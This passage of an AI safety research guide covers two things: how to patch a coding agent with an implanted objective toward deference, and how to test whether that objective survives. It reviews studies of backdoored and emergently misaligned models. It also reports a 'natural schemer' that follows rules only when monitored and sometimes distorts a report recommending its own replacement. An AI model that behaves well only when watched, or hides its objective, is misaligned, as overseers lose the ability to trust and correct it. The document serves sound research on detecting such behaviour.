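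Steering towards sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful. A vector made from answers in which a model consents to proposed changes might do the same, since consenting and complying are similar. Developers should test this directly, because a vector that makes the agent agreeable to everyone has changed more than its deference to its operator.

### Checks for this recipe

Developers can look for the same kind of overlap with their agent's objective. They need a direction $u$ that carries it, such as the weights of a preference probe or the average difference between answers that favour finishing and answers that favour something else. The overlap is

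$$\cos(v,u) = \frac{v \cdot u}{|v|\,|u|}$$

In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. Real steering vectors overlap more than random ones, so vectors for unrelated traits, such as formality, are a better comparison. A small overlap can still matter. A cosine of 0.16 means $u$ accounts for about 2.6% of the vector's squared length. In one of the Llama tests by Azizi and colleagues, a sharp component of that size accounted for nearly all of a steering vector's effect on the model's predictions.

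If the overlap is large, developers can remove it by replacing $v$ with $v - (v \cdot u)u$, where $u$ is scaled to length 1. If the agent still stops when asked and its ordinary choices return to normal, they have a better patch. If it no longer stops, the part of the vector that produced deference also overlapped with the objective. They could then try making the vector from questions in another format, since Braun and colleagues got very different vectors that steered equally well.

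Developers shouldn't identify these overlaps by feeding the vector directly into a sparse autoencoder. When Mayne and colleagues did this with the corrigibility vector, four of the five strongest features were the same as for a vector of zeros. Running the autoencoder on the deferring and resisting activations separately, then subtracting one result from the other, would avoid some of the problems they found.

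Adding random vectors of the same length as $v$ shows how much damage any disturbance of that size does to the model. Suppose the starting model favours finishing in 80% of ordinary scenarios and the patched model in 70%. If twenty random vectors at the same layer also lower the figure to about 70%, $v$ is probably just too long. If they leave it at 80%, something about the direction of $v$ is weakening the preference. Random directions may have little effect on later layers, so developers should also try vectors of the same length for unrelated traits.

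The last check is to repeat the shutdown tests and the ordinary choice scenarios at several values of $\alpha$, including negative ones, with $\alpha = 0$ as the baseline. A negative $\alpha$ should make the agent resist stop requests more. If the vector affects only deference, the agent's ordinary choices should stay the same whether $\alpha$ is positive or negative. If the agent favours finishing more at $\alpha = -1$ and less at $\alpha = +1$ in those scenarios, the vector also affects the objective.

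Tan and colleagues summarise such a series by the slope of a line through the log-probability gaps. Developers could compute one slope for stop requests and another for ordinary choices, and look for a vector that gives a steep slope for stop requests and a flat one for ordinary choices. They should also compute the ordinary-choice slope separately for each scenario, because opposite changes can cancel out in the average.

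## When later training hides an earlier disposition and when it erases it

No one has yet published an experiment that adds a deference patch to a model with a known objective, but researchers have run several similar ones. They gave a model one disposition, trained it on something else, and checked how much of the first remained. Sometimes the first disposition remained but was hidden, and sometimes it disappeared after a few hundred unrelated examples.

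In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that this behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. This early result suggested that hidden dispositions are durable, but it may not apply to a coding agent that favours finishing on every job, because Hubinger and colleagues had tied the misbehaviour to a trigger from the start.

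### Harmless chat on top of insecure code

Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This can happen even when only a rank-1 adapter is trained. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary requests with helpful and harmless answers written by GPT-4.1. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers per question from each of three training runs. They did this both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code data.

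After training on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions (the write-up gives the rate as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another). With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%. For GPT-4o without any of this training, the rate was 0%.

Dubiński and colleagues stress that some misalignment remained where a standard test would miss it, and that seems right. They saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which they trained on up to about 43,000 harmless examples, and again with a different source of harmless data. Other coding cues, even a note that the user was a Python programmer, also brought out more misalignment.

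For a surface patch, though, very little misalignment remained. If nearly all of the 2,400 answers counted, 0.41% is about ten answers. In earlier work on the same insecure-code data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to standard questions and 65% of the time to prompts with a coding flavour. Those prompts weren't identical to the later ones, but the later training evidently removed nearly all of the misalignment even when the cue was present. If developers had wanted to preserve broad misalignment, this patch would have failed its preservation test badly.

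Other later training has left much more of the earlier disposition in place. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, whose models had learned to reward hack and become more broadly misaligned. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted as agents.

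Dubiński and colleagues also report much larger figures from a separate experiment, in which they shuffled insecure code and harmless chat into one training set. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when 20% of the data was insecure code, and 25.0% of the time when 90% was. Without the coding prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% in both cases. Because the model learned both kinds of data together, these figures don't measure how much of an existing disposition survives later training.

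The cue can also be a topic. In another mixed set, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to a matching question that didn't mention fishing.

The coding agent could end up in a similar state. Suppose its developers used documents about database migrations to implant its drive to finish, and after the patch it favours finishing only on database migrations. A test with only migrations would suggest that the objective had survived, and a test without any would suggest that it had gone. Both conclusions would be wrong, because an objective has to show up consistently across situations, and what survived would be a narrower disposition than the original. The developers should test both kinds of scenario and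 report the results separately.

### An objective that survives behind compliance

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published experiment to a patch over a known objective. They gave Kimi K2.6 the objective of maximising the total help it provides to everyone over time. They first trained it on 11,298 synthetic documents describing a model that values rules, and its own continued operation, only for the help they make possible. They then used 718 examples of an agent at work to reinforce these traits.

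A hundred of those examples taught the model to recognise whether someone was monitoring a session, without showing an agent behaving differently when monitored. Most came in pairs, one monitored and one not, in which the agent took identical actions. Every stage of training used a rank-8 adapter.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following a company rule that made it less helpful, such as one to sell customers a more expensive plan than they needed. According to the company's documents, a reviewer who found a violation could take the model out of service.

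The model could earn this reward by always complying or by complying only when watched. To see why the reward can't distinguish between the two, write the average reward in training as

$$J = p\,R_{\text{watched}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{unwatched}}$$

where $p$ is the share of training episodes in which the model can find out that someone is monitoring it. A model that always complies and one that complies only when watched do the same thing in monitored episodes, so they get the same $R_{\text{watched}}$. They differ only in $R_{\text{unwatched}}$. But Mitrani Hadida and colleagues trained on monitored episodes alone, which makes $p$ equal to 1 and removes the second term.

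Training would have favoured always complying if one episode in ten had appeared unmonitored and still counted towards the reward. With 1 point for complying and 0 for not, a model that always complied would have averaged 1.0, while one that complied only when it appeared to be monitored would have averaged 0.9.

With no difference in reward, the outcome depends on what the model was already inclined to do. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely complied. When it did, it usually wrote in its reasoning that breaking the rule could get it taken out of service, which would stop it from helping anyone in the future. Another model, acting as judge, found this motive in 71% to 100% of the compliant episodes, depending on the setting. Since compliance earned the reward, training strengthened the reasoning that led to it.

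The oversight flip, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance, rose in all three settings. In the table below, the flip before reinforcement learning was measured on the model that every run started from. The flip afterwards is the average over four training runs, each measured when its monitored compliance had stopped improving. The last column shows the range across the same runs near the end of training, based on smaller evaluations.

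| Setting | Flip before | Flip after | Flip near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a plan | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Skipping code checks | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.29 to 0.98 |
| Withholding answers | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.00 to 0.33 |

The objective seems to have survived best in the sales setting, where the unmonitored model still nearly always recommended the plan that suited the customer. In the setting where it had to withhold answers, further training made the model comply when unmonitored as well, and in three of four runs the difference between its monitored and unmonitored behaviour had almost disappeared by the end. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues say that 20 training steps are too few to show whether this difference eventually disappears in every setting.

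They compared the organism with a control, Kimi K2.6 given only the hundred examples about monitoring and then the same reinforcement learning. The control's flips were much smaller. In the sales setting they were 0.06, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.39, and in the other two settings there was hardly any flip. The control had begun with a larger sales flip than the organism, 0.35 compared with 0.10, but in its reasoning it mostly cited the rule itself. In the code-checking setting, it rarely checked whether it was being monitored, so it could hardly have shown a flip.

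The control also had far less fine-tuning than the organism, which was fine-tuned on about 22 million tokens of documents. The comparison therefore shows that the earlier training mattered, but it can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the amount of training. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues suggest a control trained on an equal amount of neutral text, which would separate the two.

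Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tried the recipe on other base models only in the sales setting, and it did not work on all of them. With Qwen3.8-27B, three of four runs reached a flip of at least 0.96. With the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the flip went from 0.31 to 0.25, so training did not amplify it. The recipe failed on the Nemotron models because two seldom checked for monitoring and a third already complied in about 59% of unmonitored episodes before reinforcement learning. The recipe had been tuned for Kimi, which may explain some of these failures.

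The researchers also warn that the flip doesn't prove a hidden objective. A model that is learning to comply everywhere may have learned to comply in monitored episodes first. One Qwen3.8 run had a nearly complete flip even though its reasoning mostly cited the company rule. To tell these cases apart, the researchers relied on the judge's reading of the model's reasoning, and they hadn't yet checked the judge against human readers. They had also worded the users' requests in each setting to elicit as much reasoning about future help as possible before reinforcement learning, and the three settings were variations on one conflict.

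The model's compliance here comes from its old objective, so it isn't a surface patch. A model that cares about helping future customers has a reason to follow the rules while a reviewer is watching. An interpretability tool that looked for an added habit of deferring might correctly find none. The patched coding agent, by contrast, should stop because of something the patch added.

The reward also concerned business rules rather than correction or shutdown. In the closest thing to a test of deference, the agent had to summarise a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. The organism left out or distorted the recommendation in 13% of cases before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards, while the unmodified Kimi never did. The organism's stated reason was usually the disruption to the people it worked for, and rarely its own survival.

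Still, the problem with the reward applies directly to deference patches. If every stop request in the coding agent's training comes from a visibly monitored session, an agent that stops only when watched will fit the training as well as one that always stops, whether that training uses supervised examples or a reward. Developers should include stop requests in sessions that appear unmonitored, in both training and testing. If the patched agent stops 98% of the time when monitored and 40% when not, the patch hasn't installed deference, and the agent's old objective may well have survived.

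### Ordinary training that erases a trait

In the experiments so far, the later training had a purpose that conflicted with the old disposition, but training without such a purpose can also erase a disposition. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers that Claude wrote in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence. This reduced the model's misbehaviour in scenarios that tempt an agent into murder or exfiltration for its own benefit, from an average of 40–46% across the two to 2–3%.

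The model also lost some of its general ability in this training. To restore it, the researchers used *replay*, training on nearly 3,000 generic instructions answered by the original Qwen. When they mixed the replay data with Claude's answers from the start, the model misbehaved in 4% of the scenarios. When they trained a model on Claude's answers first and the replay data afterwards, it misbehaved in 41%, about as often as the original Qwen.

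The model with mixed replay and the model that got the replay afterwards come from separate runs that differed in other ways. The write-up also gives two different murder rates, 35% and 48%, for the model that got the replay afterwards. De la Fuente and Conmy advise against reading much into the exact size of the gap. But even the lower figure is several times the 5% in the model with mixed replay, so the direction of the gap seems reliable.

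De la Fuente and Conmy also tested two finished models that other researchers had released. One had trained only on Claude's answers, and the other had trained on synthetic documents first. They then trained both on generic instructions. At its worst point, the first model had lost 88% of the improvement in its behaviour, and the second had lost 39%. They ran this once for each model, so the result is a strong hint at best. It is a reason to implant the coding agent's objective with documents first and demonstrations afterwards, as Mitrani Hadida and colleagues did.

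Builders of model organisms had already encountered this fragility. Researchers in 2026 tested an organism that obeyed instructions hidden in the user's prompt about four times in five. After 500 ordinary training examples, it obeyed them less than one time in ten. When asked, versions that had also been trained for honesty often reported following hidden instructions that they now ignored, which is another reason to judge a model by its behaviour rather than its self-reports. Other researchers found that training a model to talk like a pirate removed many planted behaviours.

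The evidence on how to make a trait last is mixed. In some of this work, behaviours survived better when developers had trained all the weights than when they had used an adapter, but De la Fuente and Conmy found little difference.

A trait that seems erased might still appear in response to the right cue. De la Fuente and Conmy measured their trait with scenarios about murder and exfiltration, which are probably quite unlike the answers the model learned from. If they had asked the model the kind of question Claude had answered, they might have found a remnant like the one in the insecure-code models. The organism with hidden instructions is a clearer case of erasure, because the test prompts contained the cue it had learned to obey.

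### Which differences explain the outcomes

The order of training probably matters a great deal. De la Fuente and Conmy varied it deliberately, though not in matched runs, and the two insecure-code experiments also suggest that it matters. The original insecure-code set has 6,000 examples, so adding 10,000 harmless ones makes insecure code 37.5% of the total. Dubiński and colleagues got misalignment rates of 22.3% and 25.0% under the coding prompt when they mixed in 20% and 90% insecure code, so a 37.5% mix would presumably fall somewhere between. Training on the insecure code first and the harmless examples afterward gave 0.41%. The total amount of training may have differed, so the effect of order here is only an inference.

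A patch by definition comes after the objective, so developers have to use the riskier order. They can't avoid it by training on everything at once, because then they would have no starting model to compare the patched model with. But they could mix some of the material that implanted the objective into the patch's training data. The replay results suggest that this might help, although no one has tried it with an objective and a deference patch. Developers who do this also need to check that the objective survives in kinds of work that the material doesn't cover. Otherwise they may only be measuring what the agent relearned from that material.

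More later training generally leaves less of the old disposition. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment kept falling as they increased the number of harmless examples from 100 to 10,000. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues saw their flip shrink in some runs as reinforcement learning continued. Developers should therefore save copies of the coding agent throughout the patch's training and test each one, since the first copy that reliably stops when asked may have kept more of its objective than the last.

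It is harder to say how much the similarity between the two kinds of data matters. The coding prompt shows that resemblance to the first training set can bring a disposition back, but none of these experiments systematically varied how closely the later data resembled the first. Leaving a situation out of the later training is evidently not enough to protect the behaviour in it. The 500 ordinary examples contained no hidden instructions, yet the organism that had obeyed such instructions lost the habit. Omission may still help explain why dispositions survived in the insecure-code models, whose later training was ordinary chat, and in the Kimi organism, whose reinforcement learning never included an unmonitored episode.

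Another possible explanation, which is pure conjecture, is that the outcome depends on which model wrote the later training text. In reinforcement learning, the Kimi organism learned from its own responses, which were full of reasoning about how to help the most people. In the experiment with Claude's answers, the replay text came from the original Qwen, which had never had the trait, and a model that learns to imitate its earlier self may well lose whatever it has picked up since. If this is right, developers should sample the coding agent's ordinary work from the starting model after they have implanted the objective, because samples from before then could undo the implanting.

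These experiments also don't show whether an old objective is more likely to survive reinforcement learning than supervised fine-tuning. The Kimi organism's later training was all reinforcement learning, while the later training in the insecure-code and replay experiments was all supervised. The Kimi organism's objective may have survived because the training was short, at only 20 steps of 128 responses each (2,560 in all). The organism also had a reason to comply while watched without giving up its objective, which a model with a different kind of objective might not have.

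Before patching the starting model, developers should test whether its objective survives further training, because implanted traits can be fragile. They can train the model on recipes for as many steps as the patch will need, then run the ordinary choice scenarios. If the model no longer favours finishing, a patch of that size would probably destroy the objective too, and they need a starting model whose objective withstands more training.

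The same run helps developers interpret the test described earlier, in which they briefly retrain the *patched* agent on recipes to see whether it starts ignoring stop requests again. That test assumes the recipes wear away the patch and leave the objective intact. If the unpatched starting model becomes willing to stop after the recipes, developers learn nothing from a patched agent that keeps stopping, because the recipes may have removed whatever made the model resist.

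## Side effects of patching on the rest of the model

A patch can also damage abilities unrelated to stopping or to the agent's objective. Developers need to check for this damage because it can distort the tests of both preservation and installation.

Even a few erratic choices can make a surviving objective look weakened. Suppose the starting model favours finishing in 80% of ordinary scenarios, and the patch leaves that preference alone but makes the agent pick at random in one scenario out of five. The patched agent then favours finishing in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of scenarios, which is 6 points lower and outside a 5-point margin.

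Damage can also look like deference, because some resistance takes planning. To avoid a check-in, the agent might have to notice that one is due, find work that needs no approval, reorder its plan and keep to the new order. If it manages each of the four steps 95% of the time, it avoids about 81% of check-ins, but if damage lowers each rate to 60%, it avoids only about 13%. The agent then seems much more willing to accept monitoring, although it has only become worse at planning. Developers can run the shutdown and monitoring tests on the harmlessly trained control too, to see how much apparent deference comes from damage alone.

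### What a knowledge test misses

Besides the trained behaviour itself, Wang and colleagues measure four things. A multiple-choice exam called MMLU tests general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which another model grades conversations, tests chat quality. To find out whether the organism's written reasoning still looks natural, they show a judge model some maths solutions by the organism and by the original model, then ask it which of the two wrote a new solution. If the judge is right a fraction $d$ of the time, the score is

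$$2(1-d)$$

capped at 1. A judge that can only guess gives the organism a score of 1, and a judge that is right 75% of the time gives it 0.5. The last measure looks for obvious traces of the training in the organism's activations on unrelated web text.

Researchers measured knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of reasoning in 80 model organisms from an earlier collection called Pando, each with a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car. Pando's developers had used supervised fine-tuning to make a small model answer "yes" or "no". Knowledge scores fell by only 2% to 5%, but chat quality fell by 10% to 20% and the naturalness of the reasoning by about half. One organism gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision. Chat quality fell most in the organisms with the most complicated rules. A patch that makes an agent stop for genuine requests and ignore forged ones is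 more complicated than one that makes it stop for anyone who asks, so it may do more damage too.

*Your model organisms might be fried* found a similar pattern in three released collections: the AuditBench models, models with emergent misalignment, and models trained to play characters. Most did well on MMLU but followed instructions less well, and their decisiveness scores had also shown a loss of coherent preferences. No organism stayed close to its original model on every test.

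Some organisms also mentioned their training documents unprompted. The team collected 18,584 completions from AuditBench models trained on documents about PRISM-4, without naming PRISM-4 in a system prompt, and 15.2% mentioned it or its fictional developer. Of 300 such completions the team examined, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those presented the model's hidden behaviour as a documented fact. A coding agent trained on documents could reveal its objective in the same way, which would let an auditor find it without interpretability tools.

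Readers of the note disputed how serious the damage was. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, against 100% for its original. An AuditBench developer replied that they had trained those models without reasoning, which probably explained the failure. Another reader argued that the drop in MMLU was very small and that a model trained to be poetic will naturally be worse at following precise instructions, and thought the only possible sign of real damage was the loss of coherent preferences. For a preservation test, though, that loss is the most worrying of these results.

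A model organism can avoid most of this damage. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to look for security flaws in code and keep quiet about those that a weaker reviewer would miss. The final organism scored 90% on following instructions, the same as the original model, though that test had only 100 questions and could have missed a loss of several points. On programming it scored 97%, and the original scored 98%. They also ran the preference-coherence test from the Arcadia note and report a favourable balance between the organism's coherence and the strength of the trained behaviour.

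Finke and colleagues also checked that their model organism still found the flaws it didn't report, since a model that had become worse at finding flaws would also report fewer. It named the hard flaws in its hidden reasoning about as often as the original model did. Developers need similar evidence for the coding agent. If it starts choosing quick fixes over reliable methods, they should ask it which method is more likely to work. If it can no longer tell, its choices are weak evidence of what it favours.

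These checks should be as hard as the choice scenarios. In another test, Finke and colleagues fine-tuned the original model for 64 steps on ordinary chat answers written by a weaker model. The fine-tuned model found 95% of the easy flaws, down from 98%, but only 32% of the hard ones, down from 71%. A coding agent could likewise pass an easy programming test after a patch but have lost the judgement to choose between two ways of migrating a database.

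### Preference pairs or demonstrations

Wang and colleagues also built their own organisms, which were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answered medical exam questions with a bias, such as recommending aggressive treatment whenever the patient was young. They trained adapters at many settings and kept those that showed the bias often enough with the patients meant to trigger it and rarely enough with others. The table gives average scores for the age bias, where 1 is the original model's level. "Merged" means partly blended back into the original model. The combined score also includes the activation measure, on which every recipe scored at least 0.99.

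| Recipe | Knowledge | Chat quality | Medical accuracy | Natural reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Supervised, with chat data | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| DPO, with chat data | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DPO, merged | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

DPO outperformed supervised fine-tuning most in medical accuracy, by 0.13 for the age bias, 0.10 for a race bias and 0.17 for a gender bias. For a coding agent, the equivalent of medical accuracy would be programming ability, which the agent needs to choose between methods.

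DPO may keep a model close to the original because it compares the model with a frozen reference model during training. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for drifting from the original model's predictions. At the one strength they tried, the penalty changed medical accuracy by at most 0.015, so DPO's advantage probably has some other cause.

DPO can also go badly wrong, because it rewards only how likely the preferred response is relative to the rejected one. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and the rejected response's from 0.4 to 0.001. The preferred response is now 100 times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.25 times, so the model has improved by DPO's measure, even though about 90% of the time it now writes neither response.

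Wang and colleagues added a term that directly rewards making the preferred response likely. When they left it out, the average rate of the age bias fell from 63% to 17%, but 43% of responses contained no recognisable answer. At high learning rates, the model repeated a single token or broke off after a few words. A coding agent with this fault would score very well on a shutdown test that only checked whether it ran any more commands.

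### Whether to mix in ordinary chat

The table also shows the effect of adding one example of ordinary chat for each medical example. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, the organisms' reasoning became easier to tell apart from the original model's, by between 0.03 and 0.16. The organisms had picked up the style of the chat data. With one dataset, 11.1% of their maths solutions contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. With another, the solutions had half as many lines. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving chat data out unless there is another reason to include it.

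*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends nearly the opposite, mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour, to make the traces of narrow training harder to read. The researchers trained models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on synthetic documents about false facts, mixed with web text rather than chat. One web passage for every ten documents was enough to shrink the traces considerably, but it also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, most noticeably in Llama 3.2 1B.

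The medical organisms had almost no such traces, so chat data could do little good there. This may be because their training examples were exam questions with single-letter answers, not documents that kept returning to one subject, but nobody has tested that. Adding web text can also do harm. Wang and colleagues found that the few Pando organisms trained with web text mixed in had lost about 37% of their chat quality, compared with 10% to 15% for organisms with similar rules and no added data.

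Szablewski and colleagues also tested mixing trait data with an equal amount of unrelated data. They added web text to synthetic documents, and chat to demonstrations and preference pairs. They tuned the mixed and unmixed models to show their trait about equally often, which the earlier study had not done. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle, mixing made the trait harder to identify in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four. Some of the benefit in the earlier study may therefore have come from weakening what the models had learned. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the false facts weakened much less in two of that study's three models than in Llama.

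A patch's training data has to include some ordinary tasks anyway, and these results are another reason to sample the answers from the starting model, since its own answers can't teach it a foreign style. None of these studies tried that. If developers have to use data from another source, the DPO rows in the table suggest that the side effects may be mostly stylistic. With chat data, medical accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.94. A change in how the agent lays out its reasoning doesn't obviously affect its objective, although someone with an interpretability tool might use the change to recognise the training recipe.

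### Merging back toward the starting model

Developers can also repair some damage after training by blending the patched weights with the starting model's, where $q$ is the patched model's share. For an adapter, this is the same as turning down its strength. Wang and colleagues tried it on one organism with the age bias. The bias appeared in 72% of the relevant cases at full strength and about as often at $q = 0.8$. At $q = 0.6$ and below, it fell under 60%, their threshold for counting it as installed. As they lowered $q$, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's, and the naturalness of the reasoning rose from 0.91 to 1. Some of that recovery probably came at settings where the bias was already too weak to meet the threshold.

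The race and gender biases hardly weakened as $q$ was lowered to 0.6, but those organisms had less damage to repair. Among all the organisms that passed the thresholds, the merged ones had a higher combined score than the other DPO ones, by 0.012 for age bias, 0.005 for race and 0.003 for gender. The race and gender differences are within the margin of error, so merging seems to help mainly where training did noticeable harm.

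For the coding agent, developers should merge toward the starting model, which already has the implanted objective. Merging toward the model it was built from, which lacks that objective, would weaken the drive to finish as well as the patch. Developers also have to find a suitable $q$ for each patch, because a medical bias held up at 0.8 but nobody has shown that deference would too.

Merging can also help developers distinguish deference from damage to the model's abilities. Suppose that at $q = 0.8$ the agent still stops when asked, but starts avoiding check-ins again just as its programming scores recover. It may have accepted monitoring earlier because it was planning poorly. The patch might also have become too weak to affect monitoring, so developers would have to compare the result with the starting model that had only harmless training.

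### Why one patched model isn't enough

The training method affects how easily tools can read a model, so testing only one patched model can be misleading even if that model has no visible damage. Szablewski and colleagues compared seven methods. In six, they fine-tuned a finished model on preference pairs, demonstrations or synthetic documents, each with and without unrelated data. In the seventh, they worked the trait into the data for the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise by accident.

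Adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data got nearly all versions of a trait to show it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the version made the seventh way. A model also tried to guess the trait from ordinary outputs alone. It often guessed correctly for the submarine models trained on documents, so the main comparison leaves them out.

An activation oracle identified the trait only 10.8% of the time in models made with the seventh method, about a quarter of its average across all the methods. Otherwise, no ranking of the methods was consistent across the three traits, and switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed the ranking. The source of the training data also affected the results. Changing only the order of the examples had very little effect, but this was tested only on the cake-baking trait, which the tools identified poorly anyway.

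A tool's success on one patched agent is therefore weak evidence that it would work on another that defers just as often. Developers should patch the same starting model with several recipes and tune each so that the patched models defer equally often. They can tune a steering vector through its strength $\alpha$, and the other recipes through $q$ or the amount of training. Each version then needs its own preservation test, because the extra training that brings a weak patch up to the common rate may also overwrite the objective.

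A tolerance of 6 points is too loose when nearly every agent stops nearly every time. An agent that ignores 1% of stop requests would count as matched with one that ignores five times as many. Developers could instead match the agents on harder cases, such as requests that arrive one command before the job is done, where stop rates might be nearer 70%. They should also match monitored and unmonitored sessions separately.

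The versions should also be about equally damaged. Wang and colleagues found that damage was related to how much tools could read from a model, but not in a consistent direction. Race-bias organisms with better medical accuracy gave more revealing readings (a correlation of 0.49), while gender-bias organisms with better chat quality gave less revealing ones (−0.40). These are only correlations, but because their signs differ, they offer no simple way to correct for damage afterwards. Developers also shouldn't simply tune their models until the scores look good. Both Wang and colleagues and *your model organisms might be fried* warn that a model could do well on such measures and still be unrealistic.

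The deeply deferential models need the same variety, so that a tool can't do well just by recognising the recipe. Since the results for OLMo and Gemma differed, developers should use starting models from at least two families. Four recipes and two families would give eight shallow models and, if every recipe can produce a deep counterpart, eight deep ones.
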